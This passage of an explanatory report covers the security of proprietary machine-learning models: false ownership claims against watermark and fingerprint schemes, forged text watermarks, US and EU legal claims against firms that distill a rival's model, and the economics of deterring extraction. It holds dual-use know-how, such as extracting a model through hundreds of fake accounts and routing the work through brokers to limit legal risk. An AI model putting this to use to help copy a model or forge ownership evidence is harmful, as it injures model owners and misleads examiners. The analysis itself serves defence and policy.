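In the earlier example, a suspect model gave the secret label to 25 of 50 triggers. This would happen by chance about once in a trillion tests if an unrelated model matched each trigger 10% of the time. But the owner chooses the triggers, and some are much easier to match than others. If unrelated models match each trigger 20% of the time, 25 or more matches occur about once in 480,000 tests. At 30%, they occur about once in 420 tests, and at 40%, about once in ten.

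Jian Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) that a dishonest accuser can push the rate far above 40%. Classifiers trained for the same task share many weaknesses, so a picture altered to fool one often fools others. An accuser who presents such pictures as triggers can falsely claim ownership of models unrelated to their own. The accuser doesn't need to have seen the suspect model, so even triggers registered before that model existed can produce a false match.

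The researchers tested six schemes. Five appear above: the trigger sets of Adi and colleagues, entangled watermarks, DAWN, conferrable adversarial examples and dataset inference. The sixth is a "blind" watermark from 2019, whose triggers look almost exactly like ordinary training pictures.

An examiner also needs a threshold, the share of triggers a suspect model must match to count as a copy. Jian Liu and colleagues used honest triggers to measure the match rates of independent models and of real copies, then set the threshold halfway between the two. They consider this the most sensible choice in practice. The table compares this threshold with the match rates of two suspect models that were not copies. One was a CIFAR-10 classifier with a different architecture and training pictures from the accuser's model, and the other was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces.

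| Scheme | CIFAR-10: threshold | CIFAR-10: innocent model | Amazon: threshold | Amazon: innocent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 29.0% | 94.3% | 42.4% | 68.4% |
| Entangled watermarks | 32.9% | 69.3% | 2.9% | 68.0% |
| Blind watermark | 61.5% | 94.3% | 55.5% | 68.4% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 69.3% | 26.0% | 68.0% |
| Conferrable examples | 57.5% | 94.3% | 28.5% | 68.4% |
| Dataset inference (score) | 81.4% | 100% | 14.1% | 99.9% |

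Both innocent models failed every test. When the triggers for Adi and colleagues' scheme were chosen honestly, no independent CIFAR-10 model had matched more than 10% of them.

A stricter examiner could set the threshold at the lowest match rate of any real copy. The paper reports that only the blind watermark then resisted false claims, although its figures show that DAWN also did on CIFAR-10, where the false claim's match rate was 69.3%, below the 76% threshold. But a real thief would only have to weaken the watermark slightly to fall below such a threshold.

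False claims also require few resources. Preparing the triggers took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, plus the time to train up to ten ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose own model was 75% accurate could falsely claim ownership of one that was 86.3% accurate. But the accuser always had data from the same distribution as the suspect's training data, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer from false claims. The experiments covered only image classifiers with two to ten classes.

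*FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same problem for fingerprints. In its tests of three existing methods, a dishonest accuser could design fingerprints that made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

Dataset inference can flag an innocent developer's model as stolen even when the owner is honest. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Jian Liu and colleagues, an independent model scored as high as 90% with honest data, while one of the real copies scored only 72.8%. The method also treats any model trained on the owner's data as stolen, so two companies that separately trained on the same public dataset could each produce apparent proof that the other had stolen its model.

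### Forged watermarks in text

A text watermark has no triggers for the accuser to choose, but other people can imitate it. In experiments by An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, models without the secret key wrote text that carried a victim's green-list watermark. The detection threshold was meant to accept 0.1% of unmarked text. It accepted between 51% and 97% of the forged texts, depending on the models and the writing task, and 61% to 74% of the texts the victims had really written. (One of the forgery results, 85%, appears as 64% elsewhere in the paper.)

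Forgery worked less well when the victim model and the forger's model came from different families. The detector then accepted 35% to 42% of forged texts. For SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, the detector accepted at least 80% of forged creative writing but no more than 8% of forged book reports.

The same experiments show why an owner should check a detector's stated error rate. Models with neither a real nor a forged watermark passed the green-list test in 1% to 9% of cases, 10 to 90 times the intended rate.

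An and colleagues conclude that a watermark is "no longer a reliable proof of origin". Their green-list results support this for a single text. Evidence of extraction is less direct, because the owner tests a model rather than a single text. A developer could in principle train on forged text and end up with another model's watermark without ever using that model's replies. The experiments don't show whether a forged watermark is strong enough to pass to a model trained on the forged text.

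### Innocent inheritance

As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, correctly detecting a genuine watermark doesn't show that the suspect model's maker extracted anything. A positive result from WM-Basin means that the model learned from text marked with the owner's key, which can happen in several ways without extraction.

People post chatbot replies on web pages, which developers use as training data. Replies also end up in public datasets, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M. A data supplier might sell watermarked replies to a developer as original work, and the developer would then have trained on extracted material without knowing it.

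A developer can also inherit a watermark by starting from someone else's model. Two of the 24 starting models in Chang and colleagues' experiments were small models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model and released to the public. If DeepSeek had watermarked R1's replies, anyone who built on these models could have inherited the watermark without sending R1 a query. Owners want watermarks to be durable, but durability makes such inheritance more likely.

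Sometimes there is no surrogate. A company may pass its customers' questions to the owner's model and show them the replies. These replies would carry the watermark at full strength, while a surrogate's output usually carries it much more weakly, so an unusually strong match may be a sign of resale instead of extraction.

A few watermarked web pages alone are unlikely to cause a match. WM-Basin with a three-token window did no better than chance when 10% or less of a small training set carried the watermark. A match is more plausibly caused by a dataset made mostly of one model's replies, or by a starting model trained on them. Both will probably become more common now that Anthropic watermarks its models' text.

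Suppose that 1,000 models compete with the owner's. Ten are extracted copies, and another 20 learned the watermark from public sources (both numbers are invented). The test detects 45% of the models that learned the watermark, as WM-Basin did with a three-token window, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On average, it flags 4.5 copies, 9 models that learned the watermark from public sources, and 1 model with no watermark. About 93% of the flagged models carry the watermark, but only 31% are extracted copies. A stricter threshold would remove the chance match, but it would not separate the copies from the models that learned the watermark from public sources.

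### Many models and many keys

An owner might use a different watermark key for each customer, so that a match also identifies the account that collected the replies. But this multiplies the number of tests. Checking 50 suspect models against 1,000 keys takes 50,000 tests. If each test has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 50 will match by chance even if none of the models was trained on the owner's replies.

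To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, the owner can divide 0.01 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. WM-Basin cannot reach this threshold with 999 decoy keys, because its lowest possible p-value is then 0.001. It would need about five million keys. At the reported rate of 450 hours per 1,000 keys, preparing them would take one graphics processor more than 250 years.

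Narrowing the search first takes much less work. If account records point to one company and five accounts, the owner needs only five tests and a threshold of 0.002, which 999 decoys can meet. But the records must single out those accounts before the test. An owner who runs all 50,000 tests and then looks for an account that fits the best match must still use the threshold for 50,000 tests.

An owner can also run many tests on a single suspect by varying the subjects, instructions and statistical methods. If the owner runs 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, an innocent model has an 18% chance of matching at least one.

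### Committing to a test in advance

A time-stamped cryptographic commitment can prevent this kind of selection if it covers the key or triggers, the questions, the statistical test and the threshold. It also establishes who made a claim first. Jian Liu and colleagues note that most ownership schemes don't require a timestamp, and they knew of no model that had one. Without such a commitment, an accuser can wait for the suspect model to appear and tailor the triggers to its mistakes.

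But a dishonest accuser can commit to misleading evidence. The false claims in the table above would all have come with valid timestamps. Text watermarks have a similar weakness. WM-Basin's error rate is valid only if the owner drew the real key at random, in the same way as the decoys. An unlucky key can match unrelated models far more often than the stated rate, and a dishonest owner could search for such a key and commit to it instead of discarding it.

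### An independent examiner and control models

Having an examiner draw the keys or triggers removes this temptation. For fingerprints, the owner could commit only to the model, and the examiner would generate the fingerprint if a dispute arose. Watermarks are less convenient because the owner has to train the model on the triggers, so the examiner would have to take part before each release, even though few models will ever be disputed. Jian Liu and colleagues say this remedy cannot work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand.

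The examiner could instead test the accuser's triggers on models known to be unrelated to the accuser's. Testing 50 triggers on ten such models gives 500 answers. If unrelated models match 10% of the time, about 50 answers will match, compared with about 200 if the true rate is 40%. Even a few unrelated models would therefore expose the misleading triggers in the first example.

An accuser might use repeated disputes to learn about the examiner's control models and design triggers that those models don't match. Jian Liu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive. The check also relies on the timestamp, since triggers tailored to the suspect model after its release might not match any of the control models.

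For language models, the best controls start from the same base model as the suspect and are trained similarly, but without the owner's replies. In MEA-Bench, an unmarked surrogate tested strongly positive, and Shuze Liu and colleagues could recognise that result as an error only because they had trained a matching model on unmarked text. In a real dispute, the examiner may have to guess how the suspect model was trained, unless a court orders disclosure.

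Controls can expose a seriously wrong error rate but cannot confirm a very small one. In tests by Chang and colleagues, WM-Basin flagged none of 50 unmarked surrogates. With 95% confidence, this rules out only a false positive rate above about 6%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, they would have needed about 3,000 surrogates with no false matches.

### Agreement with account records

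Account records can help show who collected the replies, which a watermark cannot do. Suppose linked accounts sent a million programming questions in the spring, and a company released a model in the summer. The model carries the watermark in its programming answers but not in its history answers, and the watermark's key belongs to one of those accounts. This combination would be unlikely if the company had got the replies from web pages or a public dataset.

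The agreement between subjects is informative because WM-Basin detects little outside the subject that the surrogate learned from the victim. An innocent explanation is still possible, because the company may have bought a programming dataset from the person who ran the accounts. The owner would therefore still need evidence connecting the accounts to the company, such as payment records.

The accuser also controls the account records. An owner could regularly publish cryptographic commitments to them so that later changes would be detectable. For DAWN, Jian Liu and colleagues suggest that customers cryptographically sign their queries, so that the owner can't alter the pictures afterwards and claim that a customer sent them. Signing each query separately takes a lot of computation, so customers would sign them in batches. An accuser could still arrange for a friendly customer to send misleading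 pictures.

### How the designers have responded

Designers had mostly concentrated on thieves who try to escape detection, and gave much less attention to dishonest accusers. Some have since taken up the problem. Szyller and Asokan, who helped design DAWN, co-wrote *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. They and their co-authors acknowledge that remedies meant for every kind of scheme can be expensive, and that nobody has yet found an efficient one. *FIT-Print* proposes a "targeted" fingerprint intended to resist false claims. Chang and colleagues compare the real key with decoys and report their test's results on innocent models.

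The safeguards have had little testing. Jian Liu and colleagues tried only one of the remedies they discuss, adversarial training, in which the innocent developer trains a model to resist altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, this reduced false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the 29% threshold in Adi and colleagues' scheme, so the false claim would have succeeded there. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. This remedy also puts the burden on the wrong party, since every honest developer would have to protect itself against an accuser who may never appear.

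Jian Liu and colleagues argue for examiner-made triggers, control models and signed queries but report no experiments on them. The evidence for decoy keys is stronger, because WM-Basin's measured false positive rates mostly matched the stated ones. Those tests used randomly drawn keys and no forged text, so they show how the method performs for an honest owner.

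## What legal claims does a model owner have against an extractor?

A model owner with good evidence that a rival trained on its model's replies still needs a legal basis for suing. The usual candidates are contract, trade secret, copyright and computer access law. Legislators and courts developed all four for other purposes, and Tiwari (2026) argues in *Learning or Extraction?* that none is sufficient alone.

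The strength of each claim depends heavily on the facts, so it helps to follow one invented case. A firm wants to sell a coding model. It downloads a million programming questions from public collections and opens 500 accounts with an American AI company under false names. The firm accepts the terms of service for each account, sends 2,000 questions through it and pays two cents per reply. The million answers cost the firm $20,000, and it trains its own model on them.

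### Breach of contract

The company has to prove that the firm agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. The breach itself is easy to show, because AI companies have long banned this use of their replies. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the leading sceptical study of such terms, collected these examples:

| Company | Date of terms | What customers may not do |
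|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Develop products that "supplant or compete with our Services", including by training AI models |
| Google | May 2024 | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" |

These versions are old, but the bans remain common. According to IBTimes UK's October 2026 article *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI's Services Agreement prohibits customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions.

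Agreement is also fairly easy to prove against someone who opened an account. Most US courts hold that people accept a website's terms by using it, as long as the site gave them reasonable notice. But in *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a California federal court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public data from Facebook and Instagram without using an account. The firm in our example, by contrast, logged in and accepted the terms 500 times.

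The false names make the firm harder to find, but they probably don't free it from the contract. Under ordinary agency law, a business that has employees or contractors make an agreement for it is a party to that agreement, even if those people conceal whom they work for.

The company would have a weaker case if the firm had bought the million answers from an independent data broker. Only the broker would have accepted the terms, so the company would have no contract with the firm. Its claim against the broker may also fail. Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies generally let customers share replies, so someone who only runs queries for a third party might not have broken the terms.

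Extractors have reportedly relied on resellers, including the proxy services described earlier. OpenAI also complained of resellers in its February letter to Congress, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Tom's Hardware reported that some of the traffic Anthropic described went through third-party clouds. A customer who uses a model through a cloud provider may have a contract with that provider instead of the model's owner. To hold an extractor to the owner's terms when it used a reseller, the owner would have to show that the reseller was acting on the extractor's behalf.

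### What the breach is worth

Contract damages normally compensate the claimant for a loss rather than punish the other party or take away its gains. The company in our example has received its usual price for every answer, so its loss is the customers who will later choose the rival coding model. It would have to show how many left because of the extraction, and not because of the rival's own engineering or some other competitor.

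At the $25 per answer assumed earlier for human experts, the firm has saved $25 million. This figure is of little use in a contract claim because it measures the firm's saving rather than the company's loss. Henderson and Lemley also expect damages to be hard to establish, partly because AI companies disclaim ownership of the replies at issue.

A court order to stop selling the surrogate would be worth more to the company than damages. To get one, the company usually has to persuade the court that money would not be an adequate remedy.

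The company could also charge for training in its terms, say $1 for each reply used to train a competing model. A firm that trained on a million replies would then owe $1 million, and nobody would have to count lost customers. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are less likely to strike down a promise to pay than a ban on copying. But a court might refuse to enforce the fee if it looked more like a penalty than a genuine price.

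### Can copyright law override the terms?

In the United States, contract law belongs mainly to the states, while copyright law is federal. The federal Copyright Act can displace, or *preempt*, state-law claims that interfere with it. Courts recognise two forms:

- *Express preemption*: Section 301(a) of the Act removes state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the state claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.
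- *Conflict preemption*: a state-law claim fails if enforcing it would obstruct the purposes of copyright law.

Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training competing models are the terms most likely to fail in this way. In their view, someone who cannot claim copyright in a text shouldn't be able to recreate copyright by posting terms on a website.

Courts disagree about how far this argument extends. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the licence on a commercial database. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many other courts have followed this decision.

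The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the opposite view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website where fans transcribed song lyrics. It didn't own the lyrics, but its terms banned copying them, and it accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. The court held that Genius's claim was in substance a copyright claim, which only the owners of the lyrics could bring. Henderson and Lemley consider the facts almost identical to those of distillation.

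*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is the most important decision for the sceptics. Bright Data collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X sued under its terms because its users, not X, owned the posts. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in northern California dismissed the claims over copying and selling the data. He gave three reasons:

- X had only a non-exclusive licence to the posts, yet it was trying to exclude others from using them.
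- Enforcing the terms would let X override fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.
- X would gain control over material that Congress had deliberately left free, such as user names and counts of "likes".

Henderson and Lemley argue that all three objections apply to a ban on training competing models. They add that AI companies themselves train on other people's text and defend this as fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), as Tiwari recounts, a court accepted this defence for books Anthropic had obtained legitimately, but not for its permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the authors' lawsuit for $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). A judge who knows this history may have little sympathy for an AI company that complains about unauthorised training.

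Competition law gives the firm another defence. A company can generally refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious when it requires customers to agree not to compete with it. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a court refused to dismiss a complaint alleging that LinkedIn had given preferential data access to companies that signed non-competition agreements.

### How well the sceptical case fits the 500 accounts

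The sceptical argument is weaker in our firm's case than in Bright Data's. Bright Data copied posts anyone could already read. Our firm used the company's computers to generate a million new answers, through accounts it could open only by accepting the terms. The company can argue that it is enforcing a customer's promise about how it would use a service, and that anyone who never made the promise remains free to build a coding model.

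Judge Alsup also distinguished the terms X imposed on hundreds of millions of people from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A negotiated agreement with a large business customer should therefore be more likely to be enforced than standard terms accepted with a click. His decision doesn't bind other courts, and Henderson and Lemley concede that some terms may be enforceable against a direct customer, especially in the Seventh Circuit. But a company whose terms require all disputes to be heard in California would have to argue its case in the state where *X Corp.* was decided.

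The company could also reply that a machine wrote the answers. Section 301(a) covers only works within the general subject matter of copyright, so if machine-written text falls outside that subject matter, express preemption does not apply. Henderson and Lemley think courts should treat such text like the facts in a book, which nobody can own but which still fall within the scope of preemption. They acknowledge that no court had decided the point. Even if the company won on it, the firm could still argue conflict preemption.

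The end of *hiQ v. LinkedIn* is also encouraging for owners. hiQ, a data analytics business, is best known for an early victory over LinkedIn on computer access. But in November 2022, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who created false accounts. The next month, both sides agreed to a judgment that ended the case, under which hiQ owed $500,000 and had to stop scraping. An agreed judgment doesn't settle the law for anyone else, but this one shows that breaking a ban on false accounts can have consequences.

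Breach of contract is therefore the company's best claim. The company could probably prove the breach, and preemption is a serious risk but might not defeat the claim. It is less clear whether the company would recover much more than its legal costs.

### Trade secrets

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the model owner must identify information that is valuable because others don't know it, show that it took reasonable measures to keep that information secret, and prove that the extractor obtained or used it wrongfully. The Act's definition of "improper means" includes misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but expressly excludes reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it.

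The main obstacle to a trade secret claim is identifying the secret. The model's weights probably qualify, but the extractor never obtained them. The extractor did obtain the model's replies, but the owner sends those to paying customers, who are usually free to publish them.

According to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a California federal court in a 2026 case dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed while using its public AI tool. The ideas weren't secret, because she had shared them with a company that owed her no duty of confidentiality, and owning the outputs didn't change that. An extractor could likewise argue that the replies an AI company has sent to its customers aren't secret.

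*Compulife v. Newman* is the best precedent for the owner. Compulife's website offered the public life insurance quotes, and a competitor hired a hacker who used a bot to collect 43 million of them. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted in 2020 that the whole database could be a trade secret. It reasoned that using a bot to collect more quotes than a person feasibly could by hand might count as improper means. In 2024, as Tiwari recounts, the court confirmed that the scraping was improper and said that conduct can be improper without being independently unlawful.

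The firm's million questions resemble the hacker's copying in scale and automation. But Compulife already had a database, and the hacker reproduced a large part of it. The AI company had no stored collection of answers to take. Its model wrote each one on request and could write a practically unlimited number. The company would have to persuade a court that the model's overall ability to write code is the secret, and that the answers disclosed enough of it. This comes close to claiming ownership of what the product does, which competitors are supposed to be able to study through reverse engineering.

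Tiwari also asks whether extraction can be improper when a customer stays within the provider's express permission. Our firm went beyond that permission, and its most serious mistake may be using false names. The names are misrepresentations that kept the company from noticing that one business was behind all 500 accounts.

In *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), the Seventh Circuit upheld a $140 million award in a case where a Tata employee had gained access to confidential documents by falsely claiming to work for one of Epic's customers. Our firm also lied, but it can argue that its lies exposed no secret, because any honest programmer could have bought the same answers. The company's best response is that no honest customer could have bought a million answers for this purpose.

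Breaking a contractual ban on reverse engineering is, by itself, less likely to change the outcome. US courts disagree about whether such bans are enforceable. The Supreme Court has allowed states to protect trade secrets partly because that protection still allows reverse engineering, and so doesn't amount to a private patent. Henderson and Lemley argue that standard website terms shouldn't be able to remove this limit on trade secret protection.

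An owner would have a stronger claim over reasoning that it hides from customers. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot AI, which has previously denied developing its models through distillation. OpenAI doesn't normally show customers this reasoning and has threatened to ban users who try to reveal it, which helps show that the reasoning is secret and that OpenAI takes reasonable steps to protect it. Our firm asked only ordinary programming questions, so this argument does not help the company here.

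If the company could overcome these obstacles, trade secret law would offer far more than contract law. It also covers people who obtain a secret indirectly, as long as they knew or had reason to know that someone had acquired it improperly. A firm that used a broker to obtain the secret could therefore still be liable. A court can order the firm to stop using the secret and award the company damages for its own losses and the firm's unjust gains, plus up to twice that sum if the firm's conduct was wilful and malicious.

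A court might then consider the $25 million saving, since the award against Tata was based on the research costs Tata had avoided. But the Second Circuit rejected an award of avoided costs in *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), where the owner's secrets had kept their value and an injunction already prevented further use.

### Reverse engineering in the European Union

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 also protects reverse engineering. Article 3 makes it lawful to acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. The same applies to a product that someone lawfully possesses, if they have no legally valid duty to limit what they learn from it.

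If our firm were in France, it would argue that the company offers its model to the public and that sending questions is a form of testing. The company would reply that it sells only restricted access, and that the firm accepted a duty not to use the answers for a competing model. The Directive's preamble supports the company because it allows parties to agree by contract not to reverse engineer a product, though it adds that the law may limit such agreements. The Directive doesn't clearly settle whether a clause in standard terms is enough to prohibit reverse engineering when almost anyone can open an account.

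Under Article 4, acquiring a secret is unlawful if it is contrary to honest commercial practices, and a court could easily find that using false names for 500 invented customers meets that test. The company would still have to identify a secret that the firm acquired.

If a trade secret claim succeeded, a court could forbid further use of the secret. It could also order the extractor to withdraw goods that benefit significantly from the secret, although lawyers would probably argue about whether an online model counts as "goods".

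### Copyright

To win a copyright infringement claim, the model owner must prove that it owns a copyright and that the extractor copied protected expression. It could try to argue this for the model's weights, behaviour or replies.

The firm copied neither the company's weights nor its code. Copyright can protect code because programmers write it, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that it protects weights, since an automated training process sets billions of numbers that no person chooses individually.

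Copyright does not cover the model's behaviour, because section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. A coding model that solves the same problems as another has reproduced the other model's function, which competitors are free to do.

The firm copied the replies, but copyright may not protect them. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Thaler had named a machine as the only author, so the case doesn't settle how much a person must contribute. Henderson and Lemley think that if anyone has a claim to a chatbot's reply, it is more likely to be the user whose creative prompt shaped it than the AI company. That would favour the people who wrote the programming questions. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind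 of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody owns the outputs.

The companies have also given away whatever rights they might have. OpenAI's consumer terms, as Henderson and Lemley quoted them, transferred all its rights in the output to the user. Anthropic's terms did so only for users who complied with them. Our firm would not have complied, but Anthropic would probably have no copyright to withhold.

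A copyright claim can be much stronger when people wrote the copied text. Ross Intelligence trained a legal research tool on material that included case summaries written by editors at its rival, Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal court in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence for those summaries, and Ross appealed. An AI company might have a similar claim if a surrogate learned from text its staff wrote, but our firm collected only machine-written answers.

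For registered works, US copyright law allows injunctions and damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. These remedies are strong, but the company has nothing for them to protect.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, has the same weakness, because if the replies aren't copyrighted, the lock protects no copyrighted work. The US Copyright Office also said in 2024 that bypassing a chatbot's guardrails was not the kind of circumvention the Act forbids.

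### Computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a US anti-hacking law that also allows some civil lawsuits. The model owner would have to prove that the extractor intentionally used the owner's computers without authorisation, or exceeded the authorisation it had, and caused at least $5,000 of qualifying loss within a year.

Many courts used to treat a breach of a website's terms as exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court rejected this broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to obtain the information even though his reason was improper.

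Our firm's position is similar, because its accounts allowed it to ask programming questions and the contract restricted what it could do with the answers. Henderson and Lemley conclude that after *Van Buren*, breaching a public website's terms is not enough on its own to support a CFAA claim. They also think it is a stretch to call clever prompting "hacking", which would weaken the claim even against someone who extracted hidden reasoning.

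In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not count as access without authorisation. This does not fully protect our firm because the company's model is available only to account holders. *Van Buren* also left open whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can determine which parts of a computer system are off limits. In the agreed judgment that ended *hiQ*, hiQ accepted that LinkedIn could establish CFAA liability for hiQ's use of false accounts to reach password-protected pages.

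The company would have a stronger claim if it identified the firm and told it to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter withdrawing permission and tried to block its IP addresses. Power Ventures carried on, and the Ninth Circuit held that its access after the letter was unauthorised. If the firm opened another 500 accounts after such a letter, it could no longer plausibly claim to have permission. Closing anonymous accounts one by one is weaker evidence, because the firm could say that the company had never barred the firm itself.

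Even a successful claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might not bring in much money. *Van Buren* described the losses covered by the Act as technological harms, such as damaged files. The company could probably recover reasonable costs of investigating the accounts but not the value of customers lost to a competing model, so an injunction would be more useful.

Trespass to chattels, an older claim that covers interference with someone's property, is also of little help to the company. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court required an injury to the computer system itself or to the owner's legal interest in it. Our firm's 2,000 questions per account would not have damaged the servers.

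### How the claims change with the facts

A copyright claim is weak however the firm gets the answers. The other US claims depend on what the firm did and whom it dealt with. The table's assessments are rough because no court has applied these laws to a case like this.

| What the firm does | Contract | Trade secrets | Computer access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens 500 accounts under false names | Good claim, uncertain damages | Arguable, mainly because of the false names | Weak |
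| Opens more accounts after the company identifies and bans it | Good claim, uncertain damages | Arguable | Arguable, especially in the Ninth Circuit |
| Buys the answers from an independent broker | Possible claim against the broker only | Arguable if the firm knew how the broker got them | Weak |
| Trains on answers that other customers have published | None against the firm | Very weak | None |

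An extractor can therefore reduce its legal risk by getting answers through a broker instead of using its own accounts. Those answers are as useful for training as ones it collects itself, but the model owner loses its best claim against the extractor. Tiwari proposes that Congress fill such gaps with a narrow rule aimed at the method and scale of extraction.

### No known lawsuit over distillation

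As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known lawsuit, ruling or settlement between a model owner and a company accused of distilling its model, though some may have settled privately. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2024 that AI companies had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or injunctions to enforce their terms.

The companies have identified potential defendants. After the accusations of February 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By October, it had reported campaigns involving seven Chinese laboratories, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested any of these allegations.

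One explanation, from Henderson and Lemley, is that an AI company that sues over its terms risks losing and setting a precedent against all AI companies. A win might also hurt it, because website owners could use that precedent against AI companies that train on their pages. Another likely reason is that a US judgment is worth little if the defendant has no assets or business that a US court can reach.

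Technical measures also work much faster than a lawsuit. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. These are the company's own figures.

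A lawsuit could still give an owner evidence that no detector or watermark provides. US courts can order a defendant to hand over its training data, emails and payment records, which could show directly whether it used the model's replies and who collected them. But the defendant would first ask the court to dismiss the case, and a preemption argument can succeed at that stage, as it did in *X Corp.* Because its claims are uncertain, the owner might never get the best evidence of what happened.

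## Do bans, penalties and higher costs deter extraction?

No model owner is known to have won a judgment against an extractor, so owners and governments have relied on other ways to make extraction unattractive. A firm that cares only about money will extract a model if

$$B > C + p_f \, p_i \, p_m \, P$$

Here $B$ is what the surrogate is worth to the firm, $C$ is the cost of the queries, accounts and training, and $P$ is the penalty. The firm pays the penalty only if somebody finds the extraction (with probability $p_f$), identifies the firm ($p_i$) and makes it pay ($p_m$).

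Suppose a firm gains $20 million from a surrogate and spends $2 million on it. If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the firm has a 5% chance of paying. To remove its profit of $18 million, the penalty has to exceed $18 million ÷ 0.05, or $360 million. That is more than twice the $140 million award against Tata described earlier.

The table applies the same gain and cost to other extractors. All the figures are invented.

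| Extractor | Found | Identified | Made to pay | Overall chance | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm above | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | $360 million |
| Keeps the surrogate for internal use | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5% | $3.6 billion |
| Sells a public product, beyond the reach of the owner's courts | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8% | $2.25 billion |
| Sells a public product in a market that enforces judgments | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% | $50 million |

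A firm whose surrogate is used only by its own staff is hard to deter because the original model's owner cannot test the surrogate for a watermark. If the query monitor also misses the extraction campaign, the owner may never learn of it. A firm abroad may sell its surrogate openly and still ignore a US judgment. The last firm in the table is much easier to deter, since anyone can test its product and a court can seize its revenue.

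Larger penalties increase deterrence only up to a point. A start-up with $30 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so a 5% chance of paying costs it at most $1.5 million on average. Courts and regulators are also likely to demand stronger evidence before imposing a very large penalty, which lowers the chance that the extractor pays.

The extractor pays the cost $C$ whether or not anyone finds out. At a 5% chance of punishment, one extra dollar of cost therefore deters as much as $20 of extra penalty. Raising the firm's cost from $2 million to $10 million would reduce the penalty needed to deter it from $360 million to $200 million.

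### Returning less information

The owner of a classifier can return only the most likely class, without the probabilities. When Atli and colleagues tested this defense, it ruined the surrogate of the bird classifier but hardly affected the surrogate of the traffic-sign classifier.

The attackers in those tests used unrelated photographs. An attacker with pictures from the victim's domain needs the probabilities even less. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares common attacks on three small image classifiers. The most efficient attack uses pictures from the victim's domain and needs only labels and fewer than 10,000 queries, while an attack that uses only synthetic pictures needs the victim's full scores and between 2 million and 20 million queries. Returning less detailed answers therefore protects least against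 attackers with pictures from the victim's domain, who are also the hardest for query monitors to catch.

Withholding probabilities to deter extraction also takes them away from honest customers. A clinic might send retina images to a specialist whenever the classifier is less than 90% sure. It couldn't do this if the classifier returned only a label, because a 51% answer would look the same as a 99% answer.

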